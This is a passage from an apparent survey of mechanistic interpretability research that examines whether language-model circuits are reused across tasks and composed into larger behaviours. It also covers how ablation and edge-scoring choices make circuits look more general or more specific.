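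The two circuits differ mainly in the middle step. IOI uses three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of the repeated name, while Colored Objects uses three content gatherer heads. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left it at 49.9%.

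GPT-2 Medium always names one of the three listed colours in Colored Objects, but only 49.6% of its answers are right. The inhibition heads are active on these prompts, but they attend to right and wrong colours alike, so their signal doesn't help the model choose. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

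This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters needed the right answers to decide which colours to suppress. Redirecting only the negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, raised accuracy to 78.1%. Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, a more informative result because these heads work mainly by influencing the mover heads. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit. The link from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works the same way on both kinds of prompt, but the model doesn't use it well for Colored Objects without intervention. The evidence that the tasks normally share subroutines comes from the heads that detect repetition and the heads that copy.

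Merullo and colleagues also checked two tasks that they expected to work differently. The greater-than circuit has 18 components, three of which are also in the IOI circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital has 16, and four of them, all mover heads, are in both the IOI and the Colored Objects circuits. On "The capital of France is", these heads attend to "France" but promote "Paris", which earlier MLP blocks have made available at that position. The heads therefore move information from one position to another, and "copies the word it attends to" only describes cases like IOI, where that information is the word itself.

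Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large but none in the larger GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL, four movers and a negative mover, behaved the same way on Colored Objects prompts. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a bigger model has more routes to the same result. Low overlap therefore doesn't prove that two tasks use different algorithms. If a model has many interchangeable mover heads, a circuit could pass a specificity test because each task relies on different copies of the same subroutine.

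### Counting in numbers and months

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies tasks with a more obvious common structure. Its prompts for GPT-2 Small list people born in consecutive months and stop before the last month. Other versions replace the months with numerals or number words. Lan and colleagues combined the circuits for the three tasks, then removed heads from the combined circuit one at a time. Head 4.4 is head 4 in layer 4, counting from zero.

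| Head | Apparent role | Loss on numerals | Loss on number words | Loss on months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Links items of the same type | 28% | 19% | not reported |
| 4.4 | Links items that are in sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Carries the sequence to the final position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Attends to the latest item and promotes the next one | 35% | 28% | 43% |

They inferred each head's role from what it attended to. For example, they gave the model months in the right order mixed with numerals in a random order. In head 1.5, months attended to months and numerals to numerals. In head 4.4, only the months attended to one another, so the head seems to respond to order as well as type. The next item seems to come mostly from MLP block 9, since the model's provisional answer was usually wrong before that block and usually right after it. This doesn't show whether the same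 neurons inside the block serve both numbers and months.

Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, has heads with similar attention patterns. Ablating the heads for any one of the three sequences also ruined its arithmetic. The model got 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions wrong, compared with 33% of additions and 20% of subtractions when random heads were ablated.

### Li and Subramani's objection

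Li and Subramani cite both studies as cases where researchers took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. They object that a component may appear in two circuits simply because every task needs it. In their experiments, the component circuits for addition and for science questions overlapped heavily, even though these tasks have no obvious algorithm in common. The neuron circuits for the same two tasks barely overlapped.

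The objection would be decisive if overlap were the only evidence, but it is weaker against Merullo and colleagues, who also described what the shared heads do and looked for them in other circuits. If every task needed those heads, the greater-than circuit should have contained far more of them. Li and Subramani's contrary evidence is also mostly about MLP blocks. Their neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they can't show whether two tasks use an attention head for the same purpose.

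The objection is more damaging to Lan and colleagues' claim about arithmetic. They matched the heads' behaviour across the three sequence tasks, but they linked the heads to addition and subtraction by ablation, and ablating a general bottleneck would have caused the same failures. Comparing the chosen heads with random ones shows only that the chosen heads matter more than average. A test on a task without numbers would have been more useful.

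Li and Subramani also consider the opposite possibility, that training encourages reuse because it helps models generalise. If so, the shared parts are worth studying in their own right, and a circuit's lack of specificity is not a flaw in the method that found it.

### The same sums in digits and words

If reuse helps models generalise, a model should do better on an unfamiliar kind of problem when it uses a circuit that already works on a familiar kind. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 additions and subtractions in four formats: digits ("44 + 22 ="), English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish words and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits but much lower with words.

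To find the circuits, they paired each problem with a copy that had the plus and minus signs swapped. They then scored each MLP neuron by how much it contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem over its answer to the copy. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the scores would reflect what the model does even in a format where it usually fails. A model's numeric circuit is the 1% of its MLP neurons that score highest on problems written in digits.

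| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation across models | Typical correlation across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

The overlaps are 14 to 29 times the chance level of 0.005. The fourth column gives the correlation between a model's overlap and its accuracy. With only 13 models, this correlation could arise because more capable models have more overlap and higher accuracy for unrelated reasons. The last column avoids this confound by giving the correlation, within a single model, between how much a problem engages the numeric circuit and whether the model solves it. That correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian.

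The model almost always gets a word problem wrong when the problem hardly engages the numeric circuit, and strong engagement makes a correct answer more likely, though the model still often fails. One would expect this if the circuit performs one necessary step among several, since the model also has to read the number words correctly.

De Varda and colleagues compared engagement with other predictors of success in Llama-3.1-8B. Engagement did at least as well as two probes trained on thousands of labelled problems. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success about as well as engagement did in English (accounting for 11.9% of the variance in correctness, against 11.0% for engagement) and better in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%).

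These results count against the idea that the numeric circuit is just a general bottleneck, because the model would presumably rely on a bottleneck for its wrong answers as well as its right ones. But they don't fully answer Li and Subramani's objection. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell whether two formats engage the same neurons but not what those neurons compute.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers separately for each format. The overlap among the three rankings was highest when they kept 50–100 neurons per layer and fell as they kept more. A large pool of generic neurons would have made the overlap grow steadily instead.

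Naganna and colleagues then used these shared neurons to repair wrong answers. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem written as code but failed the same problem written in symbols, they copied the shared neurons' activations at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Activations from word problems worked about as well as those from code. They conclude that the formats share a circuit, which is in the wrong state when the model fails.

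The repair rate is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. The copied activations come from a run that reached the right answer, mostly from layers where a probe can already decode that answer from the residual stream. Copying them could therefore transfer the answer however the model had computed it, just as copying the final residual stream would. So the repairs show that the model uses the same neurons to express an answer across formats, but not that it calculates the answer in the same way.

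Naganna and colleagues have more direct evidence about what the neurons do. Earlier work had found that models do arithmetic with many neurons that each follow a rough rule, such as responding when the result lies in a certain range or has a certain last digit. Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons by these rules in each format. The rules assigned to a neuron in two formats had an average overlap of 0.75, although only 31% of neurons received exactly the same rules in all three formats. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because about four-fifths of the rules assigned for additions in symbols describe the result, and a neuron's output weights, which determine which results it promotes, are the same in every format. The data therefore support a shared role, but less strongly than the 0.75 overlap suggests.

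### Models as judges

Developers often use language models to grade text. A model may give a text a middling score out of five but answer "No" when asked whether it is good. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (May 2026), Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues proposed that such models form a judgement in one place and turn it into an answer in another. They studied five models on five tasks, including judging grammar, comparing the meanings of two sentences and rating restaurant-style reviews. For each task they traced one circuit for giving a score and another for choosing a label such as "Yes" or "No". They named the shared part the Latent Evaluator.

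In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two judging tasks had about half or more of their components in common. Feldhus and colleagues recognised that this could be a general bottleneck, so they ablated the Latent Evaluator and tested the models' general knowledge. They compared the damage with that from random sets containing the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. Here is the accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge:

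| Model | Latent Evaluator | Intact model | Evaluator ablated | Random set ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLP blocks | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLP blocks | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLP blocks | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLP blocks | 79% | 82% | 80% |

Feldhus and colleagues describe every model except Gemma-3-12B as modular, because ablating the evaluator generally damaged knowledge less than ablating random components did, while judgement collapsed. That is a low standard for the two smallest models, whose knowledge scores still fell by about 30 percentage points. The two largest models fit the description much better because they kept nearly all of their clinical knowledge. In Gemma-3-12B, knowledge depends more on the evaluator than on random components. Ablating just the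 evaluator's three heads lowered scores by 14 to 18 points on each of three knowledge tests, while ablating three random heads had no effect.

Feldhus and colleagues also tested whether the evaluator represents the same judgement in both formats. They saved its activations while a model was giving a text five stars, then copied them into a prompt that would otherwise have led to "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped the verdict in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and 66% on the fifth. The model always answered with one of the second prompt's labels, never with "5". The evaluator therefore seems to represent something like "this is good", which later components turn into an answer in the required format.

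The same transfer usually failed in the other four models. It flipped more than half of the verdicts in only two of 19 combinations of model and task. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the later, format-specific components, partly because they could still shift the models' answers by changing a single direction in the evaluator's activations. But the transfer would also fail if the evaluator represented its judgement differently in each format, a possibility they acknowledge. The evidence that one judgement feeds both kinds of answer is clear only for Qwen2.5-7B.

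### Addition in unexpected places

Digits and number words are two ways to write the same task. Reuse is more surprising when the prompt doesn't look like arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found such reuse in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, built from 30 million features that are each active on few inputs. They then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt and drew the result as a diagram, which they called an attribution graph.

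When the model computes "36+59", one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for other places where this feature was active. One was a table of astronomical observations, where an interval of about 39 minutes started at minute 6 and the next number was 45. Another was a list of academic citations, where the feature was active just where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36.

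They tested this case by replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should then end in 8, and the model did change its prediction from 1995 to 1998. This answers Li and Subramani's objection for this feature. Disturbing a unit that every task needs might have made the prediction wrong, but we would have no reason to expect 1998 in particular.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses addition features for intermediate steps. When it completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but they also feed features that do the multiplication. An experimenter who looked only at the addition features' direct effect on the logits would conclude that they push the model towards a wrong answer.

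These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts it captures only a small part of what happens. The graphs describe the substitute model, but the replacement experiment changed the original model.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested reuse more systematically by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Llama appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and could find the answer by moving six steps around it.

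Feucht and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between tasks. For each task, they trained a search procedure to find the directions in the residual stream that carry the result, using at most 32 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. They then copied the activations along these directions from one task into another. When they copied from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". On month questions, the swaps gave the predicted answer about as often as the model answers correctly on its own. The swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time on all three kinds of question.

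Copying in the other direction, from the August question into a plain sum, made the model answer "14". The August question never mentions 14 and its answer is February, so the swap can't have transferred a finished answer, as it may have in Naganna and colleagues' repairs. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model gave different numbers for them after the swap. When Llama got a question wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the swap still recovered the correct sum of 30 in 63% of attempts. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

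In the MLP block of layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, that all the tasks use for this addition. The neurons form groups, and each group tracks the sum in cycles of a certain length. A cycle of 2 distinguishes odd from even, and a cycle of 10 gives the last digit. A mechanism designed for months would have used a cycle of 12. The researchers could also change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours using directions they had found from plain addition alone. But they had to apply these directions at ten times the normal strength, so the directions may not be the whole mechanism.

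### When a high score on a second task is good evidence

Suppose a researcher found Feucht and colleagues' mechanism while studying plain addition, called it "the circuit for answering sums" and used the months task as a control. The claim would probably fail C3, because the swaps work well on both tasks. As worded, it should fail, since the mechanism does more than answer sums.

Now suppose the claim is that the mechanism adds two numbers, whatever they stand for. Then the same high score on months is some of the best evidence for the claim, and a low score would have been a reason to doubt it. Similarly, the mover heads' response to inhibition in Colored Objects supports Merullo and colleagues' account of how these heads work in IOI.

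A high second score supports a claim more strongly when the prediction was more precise. A general bottleneck could easily explain why an ablation that harms counting also harms arithmetic, but it would not explain why a swap produces 1998 or 14. The score is also stronger evidence when the two tasks look different. An addition circuit should work on "forty-four plus twenty-two" as well as "44 + 22", but few people would have guessed that it would also help to date a journal article.

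## Are complex behaviours built from smaller circuits?

When Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August, addition is one step in a longer procedure. If models usually build complicated behaviours from simpler ones like this, a researcher could predict the circuit for a compound task from the circuits for its parts, without a new search. The claim that this is possible is called circuit composition. It is stronger than the claim that models reuse components, because two tasks can share a subroutine even if the rest of their circuits can't be predicted.

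### What composition predicts

Take two operations on a list of letters. Reverse turns A B C into C B A. Echo repeats the last letter, which turns A B C into A B C C. Reversing and then echoing gives C B A A. Suppose that reverse and echo have separate circuits, and that a model does the compound task by running the echo circuit on the output of the reverse circuit. The dissociation matrix, in shares of performance lost, should then look like this:

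| Ablated | Reverse | Echo | Reverse, then echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse circuit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Echo circuit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compound circuit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Task specificity predicts ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Composition predicts the same values for reverse and echo, but conflicts with specificity throughout the last row and column. Ablating the reverse circuit harms the compound task as much as it harms reversing, so the ratio of the losses is 1 and the circuit fails I3, the ablation version of the criterion. The compound circuit contains both parts, so it should do all three tasks when run alone. Its R is then 1, and it fails C3 with either part's task as the control. The reverse circuit passes C3 with the compound task as the control, but only because it can't echo.

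Set operations give two more tests. The union of the two circuits (every unit in either) should be able to do the compound task, and the intersection (the units in both) should do whatever the operations have in common. Reverse and echo both have to copy letters, so their intersection might copy when run alone, and removing it should harm both operations. The zeros in the table would then be too low.

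The union, however, doesn't specify the order of the operations. Echoing first and reversing second gives C C B A instead of C B A A, yet the union of the two circuits is the same set of units. The order must come from the prompt or from how the circuits connect. If researchers had to work out that connection separately for every pair of operations, knowing the parts would help them predict very little. The circuits' positions in the network can also be a problem. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token it produces, so if the echo circuit sits in earlier layers than the reverse circuit, it can't work on the reversed list within that pass. The model would need a second copy of echo in later layers, and the compound circuit would contain units that belong to neither part.

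### Early tests with weight masks

Before researchers looked for composed circuits in language models, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) asked in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* whether ordinary networks have two properties of a modular design. These are specialisation, which means using different weights for different functions, and reuse, which means using the same weights whenever the same function comes up. They trained a network, froze its weights, and trained a mask that kept only the weights needed for one function. Inverting the mask removed those weights and left the others.

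Networks that learned to add and multiply showed some specialisation, sharing more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers. The networks tested mostly did not reuse components. In the clearest test, a network had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each sum. One adder could have computed both, but with only the weights in the mask for a + b, the network scored 100% on a + b and 1% on c + d, which is chance level. In a recurrent network, deleting the weights for a + b left accuracy on c + d at 100%, so the network had learned addition separately for each sum.

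A problem for C3 is that a high R can simply mean that a network failed to reuse a subroutine. For example, the mask for a + b has an R of 100 with c + d as the control, even though both tasks are addition.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network would have to route different inputs to the same weights without distorting them. They trained recurrent networks and transformers to turn commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP", and then trained masks on restricted sets of commands, including one in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The resulting subnetworks did much worse on the combinations left out, which the full networks could handle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. That may be right, but mask training removes weights its examples don't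 need, so it could also have reduced a general rule to the cases in those examples.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for subroutines in networks trained on a single compound task. In one version, a network received four images and had to pick the odd one out. Three images showed two shapes, one inside the other and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could learn the whole pattern as a template, or it could check "inside" and "touching" separately. They trained a mask to find weights that check one property and ignore the other. If the network has separate subroutines, those weights alone should detect violations of their own property better than violations of the other, and the network without them should do the opposite.

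The results usually went this way, both in image networks and in BERT-Small, a four-layer language model that had to check whether subjects and verbs were singular or plural. But when the rule combined touching with the number of shapes, an image network seemed to have a small subnetwork for touching but none for number. Three of the patterns, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from what the same procedure found in randomly initialised models. Pretraining made the subroutines more consistently separable in BERT-Small, but not in the image networks.

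These experiments partly counter Csordás and colleagues' pessimism by showing that a network can break a task into parts without built-in modules. But the "inside" and "touching" checks don't depend on each other's results, so the experiments don't test whether one circuit can use another's output.

### Ten operations on strings

The most direct study of composition is *Circuit Compositions* by Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), who trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on commands that edit strings of symbols. The model's encoder reads the command, and its decoder writes the result. About 83,000 training examples covered ten operations, alone and nested inside one another. The model's accuracy was at least 94% on eight operations, 85% on append and 83% on prepend.

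To find a circuit, the researchers trained a mask over the model's activations while keeping its weights fixed. The training objective rewarded the masked model for matching the full model's output and penalised it for every unit it kept. Each mask value starts between 0 and 1 and moves towards 0 or 1 during training. The results below use mean ablation, which replaces a removed unit's activation with its average over prompts for the circuit's own operation. The researchers also tested the method on small transformers they had compiled from hand-written programs, and it recovered exactly the right units.

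| Operation | Input | Output | Units kept | Circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D | A B C D | 13% | 0.99 |
| Echo | A B C D | A B C D D | 15% | 0.93 |
| Repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D | 20% | 0.86 |
| Reverse | A B C D | D C B A | 16% | 0.96 |
| Swap | A B C D | D B C A | 16% | 0.94 |
| Shift | A B C D | B C D A | 16% | 0.95 |
| Append | A B, C D | A B C D | 34% | 0.75 |
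| Prepend | A B, C D | C D A B | 39% | 0.73 |
| Remove first | A B, C D | C D | 28% | 0.97 |
| Remove second | A B, C D | A B | 16% | 0.92 |

These circuits are large given how small their units are. That may be partly because each unit is a coordinate of an attention or MLP module's output, a kind of unit that Arora and colleagues consider arbitrary.

Circuits for related operations overlap more than circuits for unrelated ones. The overlaps among reverse, swap and shift are 0.36 to 0.42, and the overlap between append and prepend is 0.46, while most other pairs fall between 0.2 and 0.3. Two random circuits that each kept 16% of the units would overlap by about 0.09.

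The repeat, echo and swap operations also seem to include copying, judging by what their circuits can do. On copy commands, the repeat circuit is right 90% of the time, the echo circuit 83% and the swap circuit 65%, but the copy circuit scores zero on repeat and echo commands. We would expect this asymmetry if the larger operations used copying as a step.

The overlap supports that reading less well. Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others, but the other circuits contain only 42% to 57% of its units. The lowest figure is for repeat, a task one could perform by copying twice. Either the repeat circuit copies with partly different units, or the method leaves out units that do the same job as units it keeps.

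Their faithfulness scores also show how easily a related control task can mislead. Faithfulness here measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, with 1 as a perfect match. Copy and swap give the same output everywhere except at the two ends. The copy circuit scores 0.01 on swap at those two positions but 0.64 overall, which could be mistaken for substantial transfer.

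### Joining the circuits

Mondorf and colleagues then formed unions of five pairs of circuits and tested each union on the six operations that take one string. The gain is relative to the better of the two original circuits.

| Union | Accuracy on the task of the circuit named first | Accuracy on the task of the circuit named second | Largest gain on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat + reverse | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.10 | Echo, 0.06 → 0.78 |
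| Swap + reverse | 0.94 → 0.60 | 0.96 → 0.45 | Shift, 0.07 → 0.33 |
| Swap + repeat | 0.94 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.00 | Reverse, 0.27 → 0.56 |
| Shift + echo | 0.95 → 0.56 | 0.93 → 0.46 | Copy, 0.83 → 0.94 |
| Reverse + echo | 0.96 → 0.80 | 0.93 → 0.06 | Swap, 0.08 → 0.27 |

Mondorf and colleagues take the jump from 0.06 to 0.78 on echo as a sign of some modularity. But this isn't composition in the sense of the example above, because repeating A B C and then reversing it gives C B A C B A, whereas echo gives A B C C. Knowing what the two circuits do wouldn't have led anyone to predict that joining them would produce echo. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the reverse units pushes the repeat circuit's activations towards something else the full model can already do.

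Another possible explanation is that a combined circuit recovers some of these operations simply because it contains more of the full model, which performs all of them. The sizes and overlap that Mondorf and colleagues report imply that the union of the repeat and reverse circuits has about 28% of the units, compared with 20% for repeat alone. They don't compare this union with the repeat circuit plus enough random units to match its size.

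All five unions did worse on both of their original tasks, sometimes far worse, and these losses matter as much as the gains. They may be partly due to the ablation averages, the fixed values given to units outside the union. These averages come from the circuit named first, so they preserve whatever that operation's prompts have in common. In all five cases, the circuit named first kept more of its accuracy than the second. The reverse units may therefore still be able to reverse, but not when the rest of the model holds values typical of a repeat command.

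The model had learned nested commands, so the obvious test would be to run a union of two circuits on a command that nests their operations. Mondorf and colleagues report results for unions only on the separate operations. They also use intersections only to measure overlap, and don't run the shared units alone to see whether they copy.

### Unions in pretrained models

Plain unions have had mixed success in larger, pretrained models. According to *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026), *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) joined two GPT-2 circuits while largely preserving what each could do. Wei and colleagues' own plain unions did much worse in HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, where they found one circuit for detecting each of 39 English vowels and consonants. Some circuits kept 2–3% of the weights and others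 15–20%, and a union of the two kinds behaved like its denser member. Even circuits of equal density interfered with each other, because a weight that one needed could harm the other.

They got around this by rescaling the circuits and merging them one weight matrix or set of connections at a time, keeping a merge only if every phoneme detector stayed almost as accurate as before. The merged system transcribed two-sound syllables with 64.8% accuracy, compared with 66.0% when the detectors ran separately. Of the merged parts, 99.5% were shared by at least some of the detectors and 30.3% were shared by all of them.

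This is good evidence that many circuits can tolerate sharing. It is weaker evidence that HuBERT composes them, since the researchers chose which circuits to merge by testing the merges. The system also combines the sounds into syllables outside the merged circuits. A separate circuit determines whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, and the system then puts the two detected sounds in that order.

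*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a search for one circuit on a mixture of prompts from two tasks. Between 88% and 99% of the mixed circuit's edges belonged to at least one of the two single-task circuits. The mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks, even though the single-task circuits transferred poorly to each other. This is weak evidence that complex behaviours are built from unions of smaller circuits, because no prompt required the model to do one task after the other. Attribution methods also usually rank edges by their average effect across prompts, so an edge that ranks highly on the mixture will normally rank highly on at least one of the tasks. The result is more useful as a warning that a single faithful circuit can contain two unrelated mechanisms.

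### Two steps in one language model

The best evidence on tasks that really have consecutive steps comes from addition in which every answer is one too high. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave language models examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then asked for 3+3. The models learned to answer 7, which requires adding normally and then adding one.

In Gemma 2 9B, Ye and colleagues traced the extra step in off-by-one addition to a circuit that includes six late attention heads. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt whose examples were correct sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. The intervention therefore removed the extra step and left the addition intact, as expected if the model composes the two. This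 is only half of a double dissociation, because nobody removed the addition and showed that the extra step survived.

Ye and colleagues strengthened the account with a further test. They added the outputs of these heads and three weaker ones to a prompt that involved no addition, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". The correct answer was 3, but the heads' combined output pushed the model towards 4. Individual heads contribute different parts of this effect. For example, one promotes the next number, while another suppresses the original number.

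The same six heads also matter when the model has to add two instead of one, shift the letters of multiple-choice answers, or encode letters with a simple cipher. In the last two tasks the model kept some accuracy without them, so other parts must contribute. The heads would probably fail a specificity test that used any of these three tasks as the control, but would easily pass one that used ordinary addition.

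The combination failed in base-8 addition, where the model has to adjust the ordinary sum only if a digit carries. The model left the sum unchanged in 93% of the cases that needed no adjustment, but adjusted it correctly in only 14–16% of the cases that did. A model can therefore have a reusable step and still fail to apply it when it is needed.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, looked for both steps of a compound task in the same activations. One task was to find a word's antonym and then capitalise it, turning "fast" into "Slow". They averaged the model's activations over many prompts for the compound task and copied the average into prompts that tested one step alone and contained no examples. A strength of 1 means the copied average helped as much as examples of that step.

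In Llama-3.1-8B, the average transfer strength was 0.66 across six compound tasks, but the two steps of a task rarely transferred equally well. The antonym step reached 0.92 and the capitalisation step only 0.24. In the task of picking the last word in a list and giving its first letter, picking the word reached 0.29 and giving the letter 1.01. The compound activations therefore often contain something reusable for one step and much less for the other. Yang and colleagues copied the entire residual stream at the final position and reported the best layer for each step, so their method can't identify the circuits involved.

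Sometimes a model skips the intermediate step. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied tasks such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish and giving the birth year of a film's director. They applied the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at each layer to see which words the stream most resembled. In Llama 3 3B, the English antonym appeared before its Spanish translation. For films, the model could give the right year without the director's name appearing at any layer.

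This method can miss information that a model stores in some other form, but a second way of decoding the activations and experiments that intervened on the intermediate answers gave similar results. The model tended to go straight to the answer on tasks where a single fixed shift in vector space covered most of the distance from the input to the answer. Accuracy was only weakly related to how strongly the intermediate answer showed up, so the direct route isn't merely a sign of failure.

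A model that knows both steps of a compound question can still fail to combine them. Llama 3 405B failed on 39% of the compound questions whose steps it could answer separately, compared with 72% for the 1B model. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out the intermediate step.

### From small models to large ones

Mondorf and colleagues' model is a favourable case for composition. It was trained only on data with a separate word for each operation and many explicit combinations of operations. Ordinary text seldom labels the steps of a task so clearly, and Mondorf and colleagues are themselves cautious about generalising to larger models. None of the studies of pretrained language models discussed above joined two separately discovered circuits and ran the union on a task that requires both steps in sequence.

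The duplicated adders that Csordás and colleagues found are also a poor guide to language models in one respect. Their network received its two sums through different input units, while a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. Two sums in different places can therefore use one adder without special routing, and Feucht and colleagues found that ordinary sums and calculations with months share one. Duplication across layers remains plausible, because a model that needs the same step both early and late in a single pass can't use the same weights for both.

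Khandelwal and Pavlick's results come from pretrained models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so they need no such extrapolation. They affect which control task to choose. A circuit for translating a word's antonym into Spanish should probably fail a specificity test that uses finding the antonym as the control, because the model seems to find the antonym as an intermediate step. A circuit for giving the birth year of a film's director could pass a test that uses naming the director as the control, because the model may never identify the director.

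## Can the measurement itself make a circuit look general or specific?

A circuit for translating a word's antonym may also score well at finding antonyms because the model finds the antonym as a step in that task. But the test setup can produce the same score. The replacement activations, the connections left open, the search method and the choice of prompts can all raise or lower a circuit's score on another task, even though the model stays the same.

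### What replaces a missing activation

Setting a component's output to zero can hurt performance on a task that depends little on that component, because later layers may behave abnormally when they receive values that didn't occur in training. If zeroing the IOI circuit also impairs subject-verb agreement, the circuit may look general only because the intervention disrupted the network.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this problem with circuits for a copying task in five models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits kept most of the models' accuracy when the researchers replaced all values outside them with values from a corrupted prompt. When the researchers used zeros instead, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance.

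Zero ablation also removes information that is the same in every prompt, which mean and resample ablation preserve. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes the share of characters so far that are x's. One of its edges carries only the characters' positions. Positions don't vary between prompts, so copying in a value from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. Zeroing the edge erases the positions, which makes it look essential. An IOI circuit found with zero ablation should likewise include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name, while one found with mean ablation over similar prompts need not. Other tasks whose answers are names could also use that part, so zero ablation probably makes circuits look more general.

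Smaller choices in how the ablation is done also affect the result. When Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit, faithfulness was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower again when they ablated at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. An experimenter should therefore use the same ablation and the same rule for positions on both tasks, then repeat the comparison with a second type of ablation. Ablating random sets of components with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit gives a baseline for general disruption. If this harms the control task as much as ablating the circuit does, the damage isn't evidence that the circuit is general.

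### Which connections stay open

Suppose the IOI circuit includes a head's connection to a name mover but not its connection to an MLP block that helps with agreement. Edge-level scoring keeps the head's normal output on the connection to the name mover and replaces it on the others with the head's output on a corrupted prompt. Source-level scoring keeps the normal output on all the head's outgoing connections, because at least one of them belongs to the circuit. The MLP block then gets its usual input from this head, so the IOI circuit may seem able to do agreement.

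Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. Each of their prompts lists five random words, a sixth word and ten others, then repeats the first five. The model must supply the sixth. They varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They found circuits with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and discards those whose removal barely affects the output. They ran it three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

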